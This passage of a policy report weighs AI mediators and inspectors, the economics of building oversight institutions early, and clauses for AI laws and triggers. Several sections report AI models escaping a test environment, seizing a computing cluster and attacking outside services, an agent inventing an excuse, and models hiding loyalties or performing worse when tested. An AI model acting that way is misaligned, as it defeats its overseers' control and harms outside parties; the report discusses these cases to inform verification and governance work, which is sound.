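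AI companies fall somewhere between the strangers in the experiments and the governments. They already use contracts, courts and professional mediators, and they can try a tool on a minor question and drop it if it does badly. But Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies collude against everyone else, so a mediator for AI companies needs some outside oversight from the start.

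### An arbitrator waiting for cases

One established arbitration service already offers AI-drafted decisions. The American Arbitration Association-International Centre for Dispute Resolution, or AAA-ICDR (2025), opened its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party, documents-only construction disputes. Its developers trained it on the reasoning in more than 1,500 such cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. The system summarises each side's submissions, the parties correct the summary, and the system drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

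The association advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of at least 20% over ordinary documents-only arbitration. Yet by March 2026, four months after launch, the system had issued no awards, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Both parties have to agree to use it, either in their contract or after a dispute has begun, when a party with a weak case has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The lack of awards shows that a working tool can sit unused for months, even with low stakes, a trusted provider and a human signature on every decision. It doesn't prove that customers dislike the service, because contracts signed since the launch would have had little time to produce disputes.

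Arbitrators are still cautious about using AI at all, according to a survey in the Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* (2026). Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that threw out an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. But the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, as the title claims, but people who already trusted AI are also more likely to use it, and the association sells an AI product.

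Governments seem unlikely to accept binding decisions from an AI arbitrator soon. An AI arbitrator would be more useful at first if its decisions were only advisory. Forethought suggests giving an AI system the same files as human arbitrators and letting it reach its own conclusions, while the humans make the binding decision. After a hundred such cases, the parties would know how often the AI and the humans disagree, and about what, without having had to trust the system.

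### What both sides must trust in an inspector

An AI inspector has to satisfy both the inspected party, which fears that its secrets will leak, and the other party, which fears a false all-clear. Both have to trust the model, the hardware it runs on and the question it is asked.

The leading models come from the companies an agreement would cover or from their competitors. OpenAI would be reluctant to open its files to an Anthropic model, and China would not accept a model from either company. Letting each side supply its own inspector doesn't help much. The inspected party's model can block every finding if both inspectors must agree before anyone declares a breach, and if one is enough, the other side's model can report a breach that never happened. A model whose weights both sides can examine would be more acceptable, but nobody yet knows how to interpret weights well enough to rule out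 a hidden loyalty.

The hardware has to run only the agreed model, send out only the agreed answer, and erase the rest. Engineers face much the same problems with the sealed facilities for checking network taps, so an inspector that reads a hostile state's secrets can't be ready before that kind of hardware is. Erasing the memory also destroys the record of how the inspector reached its conclusion. A party that disputes the answer would need a second inspection of the same evidence, so the inspected party would have to keep the files, and the other side would have to keep hashes that reveal any change to them.

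An AI inspector that answers only yes or no can still reveal a secret, because 20 well-chosen questions can single out one number among a million. A rival who could ask freely would soon know the size of a secret training run to within a fraction of a percent. The parties therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how many anyone may ask. If they word a question too narrowly, the inspector can truthfully report that no single training run broke the limit, even though the company has split the work into several runs that together exceed it.

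Even with all of this settled, the inspected party still chooses what the inspector sees. It can leave out files, forge them, or include text written to sway the model's judgement. Nobody has a reliable defence against this. Giving the party a copy of the inspector to examine would build trust, but it would also let the party practise on the copy until it finds material that passes. Keeping the inspector secret would prevent this, but the party would then have to give a program it has never examined access to its most sensitive files. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real sets of records from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed, which would at least show how far off a solution is.

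Inspections of willing parties are much closer to being ready. Forethought's examples include a company proving to investors that it is solvent without showing them its accounts, and a manufacturer proving that its goods are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers. The inspected party may still cheat, but it has fewer resources than a state and faces court if caught.

### Would a rival accept the model as neutral?

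The behavior of leading models in 2026 gives rivals good reason to hesitate before relying on AI inspectors. In July, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported similar but smaller incidents. None of these models was working as an inspector, but an inspector would also run in a closed environment with orders to stay there. The July case also shows that copies of one model can't be relied on to police each other.

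Milder failures matter too. In Anthropic's marketplace, one agent excused a slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving house. That excuse was harmless, but a mediator that invented a concession could wreck a negotiation.

In the hypothetical race between two companies, honesty would still be the better strategy if an inspector missed one in ten violations at random, even with the larger prize for winning alone. False accusations are less tolerable because each could be a reason to abandon the agreement. If inspectors visited 20 data centres every month and wrongly reported a breach 1% of the time, they would make two or three false accusations a year.

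Testers can measure an AI inspector's random errors, but it takes many trials. They need about 300 mock inspections without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A cheat, however, will look for a kind of deception that works and use it every time. If it finds one, an inspector with an average error rate of 1% may miss all of its violations. Testers also learn little from average rates if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

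Better capability will help with part of this, because a stronger model will notice more missing files, draft better terms and make fewer careless mistakes. But the models in the July incidents were among the most capable their developer had, and their ability made the break-out possible. A more capable inspector with a hidden loyalty would be better at concealing it. Two rivals who doubt the inspector's competence can wait for the next model, but doubts about its loyalty will remain until someone finds a way to test for it.

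### Comparing the dates

The table applies the earlier test of maturity to five cases. It leaves out cost because running an AI system costs little compared with what is at stake. The percentages are guesses for the end of 2028, assuming the conditions to the left of each one hold.

| Job | The system does it well enough | Hardware protects the secrets | Both sides accept | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
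| Mediation between two AI companies | 95% | 90% | 50% | 43% |
| Arbitration between two AI companies | 80% | 90% | 30% | 22% |
| Inspection of a company for its regulator | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| Mediation between the United States and China | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16% |
| Inspection between the United States and China | 40% | 25% | 30% | 3% |

Hardware is less likely to hold back AI mediators than AI inspectors, because the parties decide what to tell a mediator. They can start with information that would do them little harm if it leaked. But an inspector is useful only if it sees what the inspected party would rather hide.

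For mediation between the two governments, a perfect AI system would raise the overall probability of readiness only from 16% to 18%, while guaranteed acceptance would raise it to 54%. Work on acceptance would therefore help far more than work on the model. For inspection between them, making any one condition certain would leave the probability at 12% or less, so the model, the hardware and the politics all have to improve.

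Forethought's 2025 paper lists several ways to speed up a useful AI application: collecting data and designing tests for the task, building software around existing models, directing computing power to it, and removing obstacles unrelated to AI, such as the lack of a trusted brand or of institutions ready to adopt it. It also warns that work on today's models may soon be obsolete, and that commercial demand will produce the most profitable applications anyway. An advocate with little money shouldn't train a special mediation model in 2026, since the next general model will probably beat it. Philanthropic help is needed for diplomacy and confidential inspection, which fewer customers will pay for, but not for ordinary business mediators.

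The first spending on AI mediation should go to practice. Two AI companies could use an AI mediator to settle a routine matter, such as a common format for reporting incidents, with either free to reject the result. This would cost little more than staff time, and it would produce the record of use between competitors that governments will ask about later. The companies could also replace the model whenever a better one appears.

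For inspection, the best thing to fund early is a large collection of mock company records, some honest and some containing violations hidden by experts. Every candidate AI inspector would have to be tested on it, whichever company or country built the model, so the collection is likely to be useful even though nobody knows which model the parties will choose. Part of it has to stay secret, and the experts have to keep adding new deceptions, or developers will train their models to pass the test. Hardware that only AI inspectors would use can wait, because the programmes for network taps are already working on most of what it needs.

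## Calculating whether to build now, wait or build in stages

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to commit to something irreversible and when to wait, in cases such as land, factories and laws. They found that waiting is often more valuable than it seems, because people learn while they wait, but this advantage shrinks for anything that takes years to build.

### What waiting is worth

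Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions such as developing a piece of natural land whose future value is uncertain. Suppose a valley, once dammed, will be worth 10 next decade if electricity stays expensive and −6 if it becomes cheap, with even odds, while leaving it wild is worth 0. The dam is worth 2 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would build it. A planner who waits can build in the good case and do nothing in the bad one, which is worth 5 on average. The difference of 3 is the option value of leaving the valley alone for now. In slightly different symbols from those of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,

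option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where D and W are the later values of the dammed and the wild valley, and E means the average over everything that may happen. Option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can do at least as well as someone who chooses before. The planner should dam the valley now only if that brings in more than 3 extra in the meantime.

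Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same point about business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the income from a factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, a profit of $100. An owner who waits a year builds only if the price has risen, and then makes a profit of $650. Because there is a 50% chance of that, and the profit comes a year later, waiting is worth about $295 today. That is about $195 more than building now,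 even though building now is profitable.

Fisher showed that these two accounts of option value are mathematically the same. Postponing has value only because the owner will learn something, and that information has value only because she is still free to act on it. Either condition can fail for AI institutions. An advocate who waits two years learns nothing if nobody tests any network taps in that time. If she learns that the taps work only after she has lost every ally in Congress, she can't act on the result.

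Hanemann pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. That is roughly true of the tools, since engineers will keep testing taps whether or not a government creates an inspectorate. It is much less true of the institutions, because nobody will find out whether rival companies can keep comparable accounts of their computing power until some of them try. An advocate can therefore learn more from a little early building than from waiting.

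Irreversibility also counts against waiting. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* distinguishes a regulation's sunk costs, the unrecoverable spending it requires, from its sunk benefits, the permanent damage it prevents. Money spent on an inspectorate that never inspects anything can't be recovered, but neither can the lead time lost by not starting one, and a disaster the inspectorate would have prevented may do permanent damage.

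### When building takes years

In the standard model, the widget factory opens on the day its owner decides to build it. In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a construction delay and found that, if the delay is long enough, more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, got a similar result for an electricity company facing uncertain demand. The company pays for each unit of idle capacity and each unit of unmet demand. When a plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty makes the company wait longer and then build bigger. When a plant takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect on the plan, and with plausible figures it makes the company start slightly earlier and build smaller. A company that waits for demand to jump before starting an eight-year project will be short of power for eight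 years, so it gains little by waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model and found that, with a long delay, added uncertainty encourages investment only up to a point and then discourages it.

These models support pre-building, though less strongly than they seem to. Demand for the electricity company's power grows on average and its plants last forever, so it will eventually use whatever it builds. An AI inspectorate may never be needed, and its staff must be paid every year. But as in the models, waiting for news is worth little if acting on it takes years.

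Bar-Ilan and colleagues also proved that the company's best decision depends on the sum of its finished plants and those under construction, because everything already under way will be finished before a plant started today would be. A funder thinking of starting an inspection body should therefore count not only existing ones but also those that other people are already paying to set up.

### Waiting to pass a law

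In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2001), Parisi, Fon and Ghei treated a new law as an investment of this kind. Legislators can't recover the effort they put into it but can usually postpone it, and changing circumstances may make it obsolete. According to Fagan and Khan, the 2004 version favours delay to the extent that the costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising, and its immediate benefits are small.

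A complete inspection regime for AI data centres meets all four conditions for waiting in 2026, so legislators should not enact one yet. Whistleblower protection meets hardly any of them, because it costs little, helps immediately, and doesn't depend on which verification tool succeeds. Data standards are harder to decide on. Their immediate benefit is small, which favours waiting, but any records missed in the meantime are lost.

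Parisi and colleagues extended their model to cases where legislators learn something from a law once it is in force. Such learning again favours trying some things early. They also allowed for politicians' preferences about timing. A senator who faces an election in two years may ignore a benefit that arrives in four, even if the calculation behind it is sound.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

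The option to wait never hurts a lone investor, but it can hurt two governments trying to reach an agreement. Suppose they are considering a joint limit on AI training. Whichever government is ahead when the limit takes effect will lose 2, whichever is behind will gain 6, and each thinks it has an even chance of being ahead. Each expects to gain 2 on average, so both would sign now. If they wait until they know who is ahead, the leader will refuse, and both will give up that average gain of 2. Economists who model climate treaties call the ignorance that makes the early deal possible a "veil of uncertainty".

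The American lead over China in AI is already known in 2026, but neither government can be sure who will lead in 2031, so a limit that starts then may be easier to agree on than one that starts at once. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, discusses the same idea in domestic politics, where lawmakers who reject a difficult reform that takes effect today may accept it for a later date. This is only a hint about treaties, because rival governments don't answer to a shared constitution as legislators do.

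Not knowing who will be ahead matters less if the parties can pay each other. In the example, the government that turns out to be behind could give the leader 3, and both would still gain. The early deal also has to last once everyone knows who is ahead. The leader then loses 2 by staying in, and no court can make it stay, so signing early helps only if the leader would lose more than 2 by leaving.

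Waiting can also make agreement easier when the uncertainty is about something that affects both sides alike. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers fear. The limit would leave each government better off by 3 if it is, and worse off by 4 if it isn't. Each government's expected gain is −0.5, so neither signs. If firm evidence of danger later appears, both will sign.

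In experiments on climate cooperation, players had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would strike past some threshold. When they were unsure where the threshold lay or what would happen beyond it, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha attributes the collapse to each player's doubt that the others would act. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments file their plans for given emergencies in advance, so that each can see what the others would do.

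Rivals should therefore agree early on the terms whose beneficiaries are still unknown, such as how to choose inspectors, divide costs and investigate false alarms. They can wait to decide how strict any limit should be until they know more about the danger.

### A formula for the choice

For a single institution, an advocate can put most of this into one line:

value of building now = q[f·B·T − (1−f)·R] − C

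- *q* is the chance that the tool matures and that somebody wants the institution.
- *f* is the probability of fit, if the tool does arrive.
- *B* is the benefit of having the institution in use for one year.
- *T* is the number of years saved, compared with starting only when the tool is mature.
- *R* is the cost of rebuilding after a bad fit.
- *C* is the cost of building the institution and keeping it going until the tool arrives.

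If the institution fits, it brings *B* for each of the *T* years. If it doesn't, the advocate saves no time and incurs *R*. If the tool never comes, *C* is wasted.

For example, an inspection body might take two years to build and need a tool that will arrive in two years, if it arrives at all. The numbers here are invented, with money in millions of dollars. If *q* = 0.3, *f* = 0.6, *B* = 100, *T* = 2, *R* = 20 and *C* = 10, building now is worth 0.3 × (120 − 8) − 10, or $23.6 million.

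The advocate could instead wait a year for firm news about whether the tool is coming and what it will look like. Fit then rises to 0.9, but the head start falls to one year. She pays the 10 only if the news is good, so it goes inside the brackets. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (90 − 2 − 10), or 23.4, almost the same as building now. If she waited a year and learned nothing, the value would be only 5.6, so the delay takes away 18 and the news adds back 17.8.

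She could also build in stages, spending 2 now to draft the law, the job descriptions and the inspection procedures, and 8 more only after good news. Fit is again 0.9, and because the drafts are finished, the body is ready a year and a half earlier than if she had prepared nothing. This option is worth 0.3 × (135 − 2 − 8) − 2, or 35.5, about 50% more than either alternative. The drafting is worth its cost if it saves at least three weeks compared with waiting.

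Stages don't always win, as the following variations show. Each changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| | Build now | Wait a year | Build in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23.6 | 23.4 | **35.5** |
| Early building has a fit of 0.8 | **36.8** | 23.4 | 35.5 |
| The total cost doubles to 20 | 13.6 | 20.4 | **31.1** |
| The year brings no news | **23.6** | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| The institution takes only six months to build | −3.4 | **9.9** | 8.5 |
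| The tool is five years away | 23.6 | **50.4** | 49.0 |

Raising the fit of early building to 0.8 makes it the best choice, because the advocate has less need of the news. It breaks even with building in stages at 0.78. Doubling the cost makes waiting better than building everything now, because she would be risking 20 on a tool that will probably not come. If the project takes six months, she can wait a year and still be ready when the tool arrives. The same is true of a two-year project if the tool is five years away. Someone who can set up a hotline in a few months should usually wait until it would be useful.

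The formula leaves out the fact that an advocate who prepared nothing would still have to pay for the institution once the tool arrived. Counting that saving would add 3 to each of the three results in the original example, so their order would stay the same.

The formula also assumes that the benefit is spread evenly over time, which is rarely true in politics. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the United States created NASA, DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the launch of Sputnik. He wants tested proposals with finished legislative language ready for the next political window, a period in which governments will adopt something they would normally refuse. If a window stays open for six months and the law takes nine months to draft, an advocate who starts drafting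 when it opens will finish three months late and may get nothing. That makes the drafting stage more valuable than the formula shows.

### How far to trust the numbers

An advocate can estimate *q* from forecasts of when each tool will be ready, but those forecasts are rough, so the estimate will be too. In the example, building in stages beats building everything now at any value of *q*, and beats waiting whenever *q* is above about 4%. So two advisers who put *q* at 10% and 60% would disagree about how much money to spend, but they could still recommend the same next step.

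Guesses about fit are more dangerous, since changing it from 0.6 to 0.8 reversed the recommendation. They are also likely to be too high, because people tend to assume that technology will develop along the lines they know. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Watney writes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers agreed that companies should train models on safety research. The emerging view is now that companies should leave it out, because models may learn from it how to evade the safeguards.

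An advocate can often take steps to raise fit instead of guessing what it will be. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have taken another act of the legislature. Winter and Bullock recommend letting a regulator set and update such definitions. Adding a few words to the bill to allow this would have raised fit, *f* in the formula, with almost no extra work.

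The yearly benefit, *B*, is the hardest number to estimate. If an agreement lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, some people would value having it in force a year sooner at trillions of dollars, and others would refuse to name a figure. The advocate can still rank the three options without one. When *B* is very large, the costs hardly matter, and the best option is the one with the highest *f* × *T*, which is 1.2 for building now, 0.9 for waiting and 1.35 for building in stages. But a very large *B* also makes almost every project look worthwhile, so the advocate can no longer use the formula to decide when to stop spending.

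### Choosing by robustness or least regret

An advocate who doesn't trust any probability estimates can look at how each option would turn out in each possible future. In Robust Decision Making, the method Mengesha recommends for AI policy, analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails, then look for a strategy that does acceptably in most of those futures.

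Another method is to choose the option with the least possible regret. Regret is the difference between what an option brings in some future and what the best option would have brought there. Three futures are enough to show it for the inspection body, with the costs now included in each result. (The figures for waiting and stages average over their remaining one-in-ten chance of a bad fit.)

| | Tool arrives, early building fits | Tool arrives, early building doesn't fit | No tool | Largest regret |
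|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 190 | −30 | −10 | 153 |
| Wait a year | 78 | 78 | 0 | 112 |
| Build in stages | 123 | 123 | −2 | 67 |

Building now is best if the early guess about the tool was right. If the guess was wrong, building now leaves the advocate 153 worse off than building in stages. Building in stages never leaves her more than 67 behind the best choice, so it is the best choice under the rule of least regret, as it was under the formula.

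The two methods give different results when the probabilities are far from even. Under the formula, building now is best if the fit of early building is 0.8, by 36.8 to 35.5, and waiting is best if the chance that the tool arrives is only 2%. Building in stages is still best under the regret table in both cases, because the table contains no probabilities.

The advocate's choice should depend on how much she trusts the probabilities. In the 0.8 case, building now is ahead by only 1.3, and an error of three percentage points in a guess about fit would erase that lead. Building in stages is sensible there because it costs little and protects her if the guess is wrong. But if several well-informed forecasters put the chance of the tool at 2%, she should believe them and spend the money on something else. If she followed the rule of least regret instead, she would have to prepare for every device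 anyone can imagine.

Which option counts as robust depends on which outcomes the advocate will accept. If she insists on losing nothing when no tool arrives, only waiting passes. If she can accept a loss of 5 but wants at least 100 whenever the tool arrives, only building in stages passes. The results of both methods also depend on which futures are included. The table above omits futures in which an official misuses the new inspection body, and adding one would count against building now.

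### Radical optionality

The most ambitious version of this reasoning in AI policy comes from Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well later, a strategy they call radical optionality. It starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
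2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth is the lead-time argument in another form. Without it, the second would be a reason to wait.

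Their measures include reporting duties for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, faster hiring of experts, and secure channels for sharing information. They also oppose federal laws that would stop US states from regulating AI before federal rules are in place to replace state ones. Most of these measures would cost companies little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

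The strategy is radical in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into it. They write that even if the money for some measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

This is the formula with an enormous *B*, so nearly everything passes, which is the weakness already described. It is still reasonable advice for a national treasury, because the sums are tiny compared with a defence budget, but it is poor advice for a foundation or anyone who has to persuade Congress. Funding one measure may leave plenty of money for the next, but an advocate who tries a senator's patience with a weak bill will have a harder time winning support for a strong one. Watney expects people rather than funding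 to be scarce, so a 95% chance of wasting a year of a specialist's time is much harder to accept than the same chance of wasting money.

The argument also holds only if bad outcomes are rare. If *B* is enormous because AI could change everything, a measure that makes things worse could do enormous harm, and a 5% chance of helping doesn't justify a 6% chance of comparable damage. Winter and Bullock partly allow for this by warning against counterproductive measures and choosing measures that should barely slow innovation.

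Their strategy also mainly covers what one government or a group of allies can do. Better testing and hiring would help the United States judge whether it wanted an agreement with China, but would do less to persuade China that the United States was keeping to it.

### Five criteria for early measures

IFP reaches similar conclusions with a stricter filter. Its five criteria are that a measure taken now should

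1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm,
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up,
3. be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear,
4. not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, and
5. not invite misuse.

We can add the third to the formula. Suppose the inspection body, while waiting for its tool, does other work worth 12, such as testing models for security flaws. The value of building now then rises from 23.6 to 35.6, the same as building in stages. More importantly, that work alone is worth more than the body's cost of 10, so the body would be worth having even if *q* were zero, and advocates of such a measure don't need to argue about forecasts.

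The fourth criterion matters most for agreements between rivals. A reporting duty that applied only to companies with published safety policies would penalize them for publishing and discourage other companies from doing the same. The first two criteria restrict what an institution may do once it exists, which limits the damage if its founders were wrong about the danger.

IFP also applies this reasoning to pacing AI research. It would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and would encourage a company to shift computing power and staff to safety research or useful applications only once it crossed a threshold. The threshold is a trigger, an event or measurement agreed in advance that activates a power or starts the next stage of spending. People who disagree about whether AI research will ever accelerate that much can still agree on what to do if it does, because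 the sceptics don't expect the threshold to be crossed.

The criteria are better for rejecting bad measures than for choosing among good ones. IFP recommends 23 measures and says that all of them pass. The criteria don't cover how long a measure takes to build or whether it will suit the tool that eventually arrives, and an advocate who can fund only three of the 23 needs to know both.

### Will somebody use the power too early?

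A regulator with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Libertarian critics of AI regulation have good grounds for this worry, and it applies directly to radical optionality, because governments would be building the capacity to intervene while promising not to use it yet.

Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule out abuse or promise that everyone will agree on when regulation has become necessary. He replies that companies should also want a competent regulator, because if AI advances quickly and the public demands action, a prepared government could respond in a targeted way, while an unprepared one would be more likely to act crudely. In the longer essay, he and Winter add that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies, and that their measures are for gathering information and hiring people, but give nobody sweeping powers. They left out any expansion of emergency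 powers because a government could use those to punish its opponents or entrench itself.

The reply is convincing for most of the measures on their list, because an official can't do much harm with a larger testing staff or a whistleblower law. But they offer no examples of agencies that held strong new powers for years without using them too soon, so their case is only plausible.

The case is much weaker for what an agreement between rivals would need. Somebody would need the power to enter private data centres, install monitoring devices and perhaps stop a training run, and critics fear such powers. White House supervision would not prevent the White House itself from misusing them. Winter and Bullock's own example of abuse is the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic during a contract dispute. A commenter on Bullock's article also pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets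 the president dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to rely on an agency's independence.

An advocate can include this risk in the calculation. Suppose that, once the inspection body's powers exist, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses them too early and causes harm of 100. Building now creates the powers for certain, so its value falls by 10, from 23.6 to 13.6. Waiting and building in stages create them only after good news, which has a 30% chance, so the value of each falls by only 3, to 20.4 for waiting and 32.5 for building in stages.

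On these numbers, the danger of early use is a better reason to build in stages than to prepare nothing. Records, trained staff and draft clauses can come first, because an impatient official could do little damage with them. The power to enter a data centre or halt a training run should come last, and no single official should be able to activate it.

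## Laws and treaty clauses to prepare in advance

To have a law ready when a verification tool matures in 2030, drafters must write it before they know what the tool will look like. They must decide what information the government may collect, who can update the definitions, what triggers the stronger powers, how officials approve a new verification method, whether antitrust law will punish companies that coordinate, and when the powers expire. They should settle these roughly in that order, since a trigger is useless if nobody is allowed to collect the measurement that sets it off.

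### Collecting information

The first clause might allow the agency to require anyone who trains a covered model or runs a large computing cluster to report at regular intervals on training, safety tests and computing power.

This is probably the power that would meet the least political opposition. In June 2026 a House committee approved ten AI bills, most of them unanimously, according to *AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. One of them, which passed 35 to 0, directs the federal standards agency NIST to develop templates for documenting AI models. The templates are voluntary, however, and a compulsory report would lose some of those votes. House floor time is also harder to get than committee support. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,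 2026).

A power to collect information can fail even after a president has approved it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. The department did not propose a rule until September 2024. The rule would have required quarterly reports from companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations or running clusters above a set speed. It was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and nobody has finalised it since. The rule would have cost companies little, but it depended on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress. Congress could avoid a repeat by writing the reporting duty and its first thresholds into the statute, so that companies must report even if the agency never issues a rule.

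### Definitions that an agency can update

A legal threshold set in 2026 may well cover the wrong companies by 2030. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory with no products on sale could have trained a very dangerous model without being covered.

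A more durable clause would define a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that meets any other test the agency adopts by rule because it indicates a comparable risk. Legislators would give up some control, and companies will worry about what a future agency might add. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, worries instead that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies, because they know the most about the technology. She would have the agency consult in public and give reasons for each change, which takes months but is a process companies can plan around.

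Since 2024, American courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a statute must explicitly give the agency the power to update definitions. If Congress leaves a definition entirely to the agency, the agency may never write one. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A default definition in the statute, valid until the agency replaces it, would prevent this gap.

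### Three kinds of trigger

Stronger powers, such as halting a training run, should take effect only when a trigger is met. The trigger can depend on what a model can do, whether an accident has happened, or whether a verification tool works.

| Trigger | Who measures it | Who is likely to dispute it | How it fires too early | How it never fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Government testers or hired evaluators | The developer, citing its own tests | Scores rise but real-world ability doesn't | The model does worse when tested, or nobody tests it before internal use |
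| Incident | Usually the company that had it | The same company, over the cause or the definition | A minor fault meets a loose definition | The company doesn't notice, or doesn't report it |
| Tool readiness | A laboratory or expert panel | Whoever would have to install the tool | A demonstration passes for a working system | Opponents keep the tool off the market |

Capability triggers suit pacing best because they can take effect before anyone is hurt, but testers disagree about how fast capabilities are improving. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A law triggered by faster progress would have taken effect under Anthropic's figures but not under Epoch's. Secret tests make such disputes harder to resolve. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government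 uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models qualify for a voluntary review before release. Secrecy stops companies from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it also makes the test hard for them to contest and impossible for a rival government to contest.

The measuring body also has to be independent of whoever would use the power. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the renamed CAISI were reporting informally to a White House office. That arrangement would make it easier for a White House to help a favoured company avoid a trigger or to make a disfavoured one hit it.

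How well an incident trigger works depends almost entirely on how it defines an incident. Nobody died when OpenAI's models attacked outside services in July, so a definition limited to death, injury or lost property might not have covered the clearest warning of the year. The June draft didn't require actual harm, according to FPF, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, which state laws include.

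Some drafters make a predicted disaster the trigger for government action instead. Anthropic circulated a bill in October that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Because the risk must be imminent, the government might be unable to block a model that steadily speeds up AI research until blocking it no longer helps. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill might even make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

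A law or treaty clause that takes effect once a tool is ready gives opponents a reason to keep the tool from becoming ready. A 2002 New Jersey law required dealers in the state to sell only handguns that an authorised user alone could fire, starting about three years after such guns went on sale anywhere in the country. In 2014 a Maryland dealer dropped plans to stock one after threats from gun owners who knew that a first sale might trigger the New Jersey mandate. The mandate had still not taken effect when the state dropped it in 2019. A data-centre owner who would have to fit 10,000 network taps has a similar reason to hope that taps fail their tests. Drafters can reverse that incentive by giving owners a benefit when the tool is ready, for example by excusing any site with an approved device from most in-person inspections.

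Halting a training run is too drastic to rest on any single trigger. A capability score or an incident could immediately lead to an inquiry and extra reporting requirements. A halt might also require a written finding and expire after 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it.

### Accepting a tool nobody has built

The next clause matters most for verification. Where the law requires proof, the clause lets the agency accept or require any method that it has found, after public testing, to be reliable enough for the purpose.

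American air-pollution rules set a reference method for measuring each major pollutant, and the Environmental Protection Agency approves other instruments that give equivalent results, including ones invented long after the law. AI verification has no reference method yet, so the first standard would have to be cruder, such as an audit by people with full access to the site.

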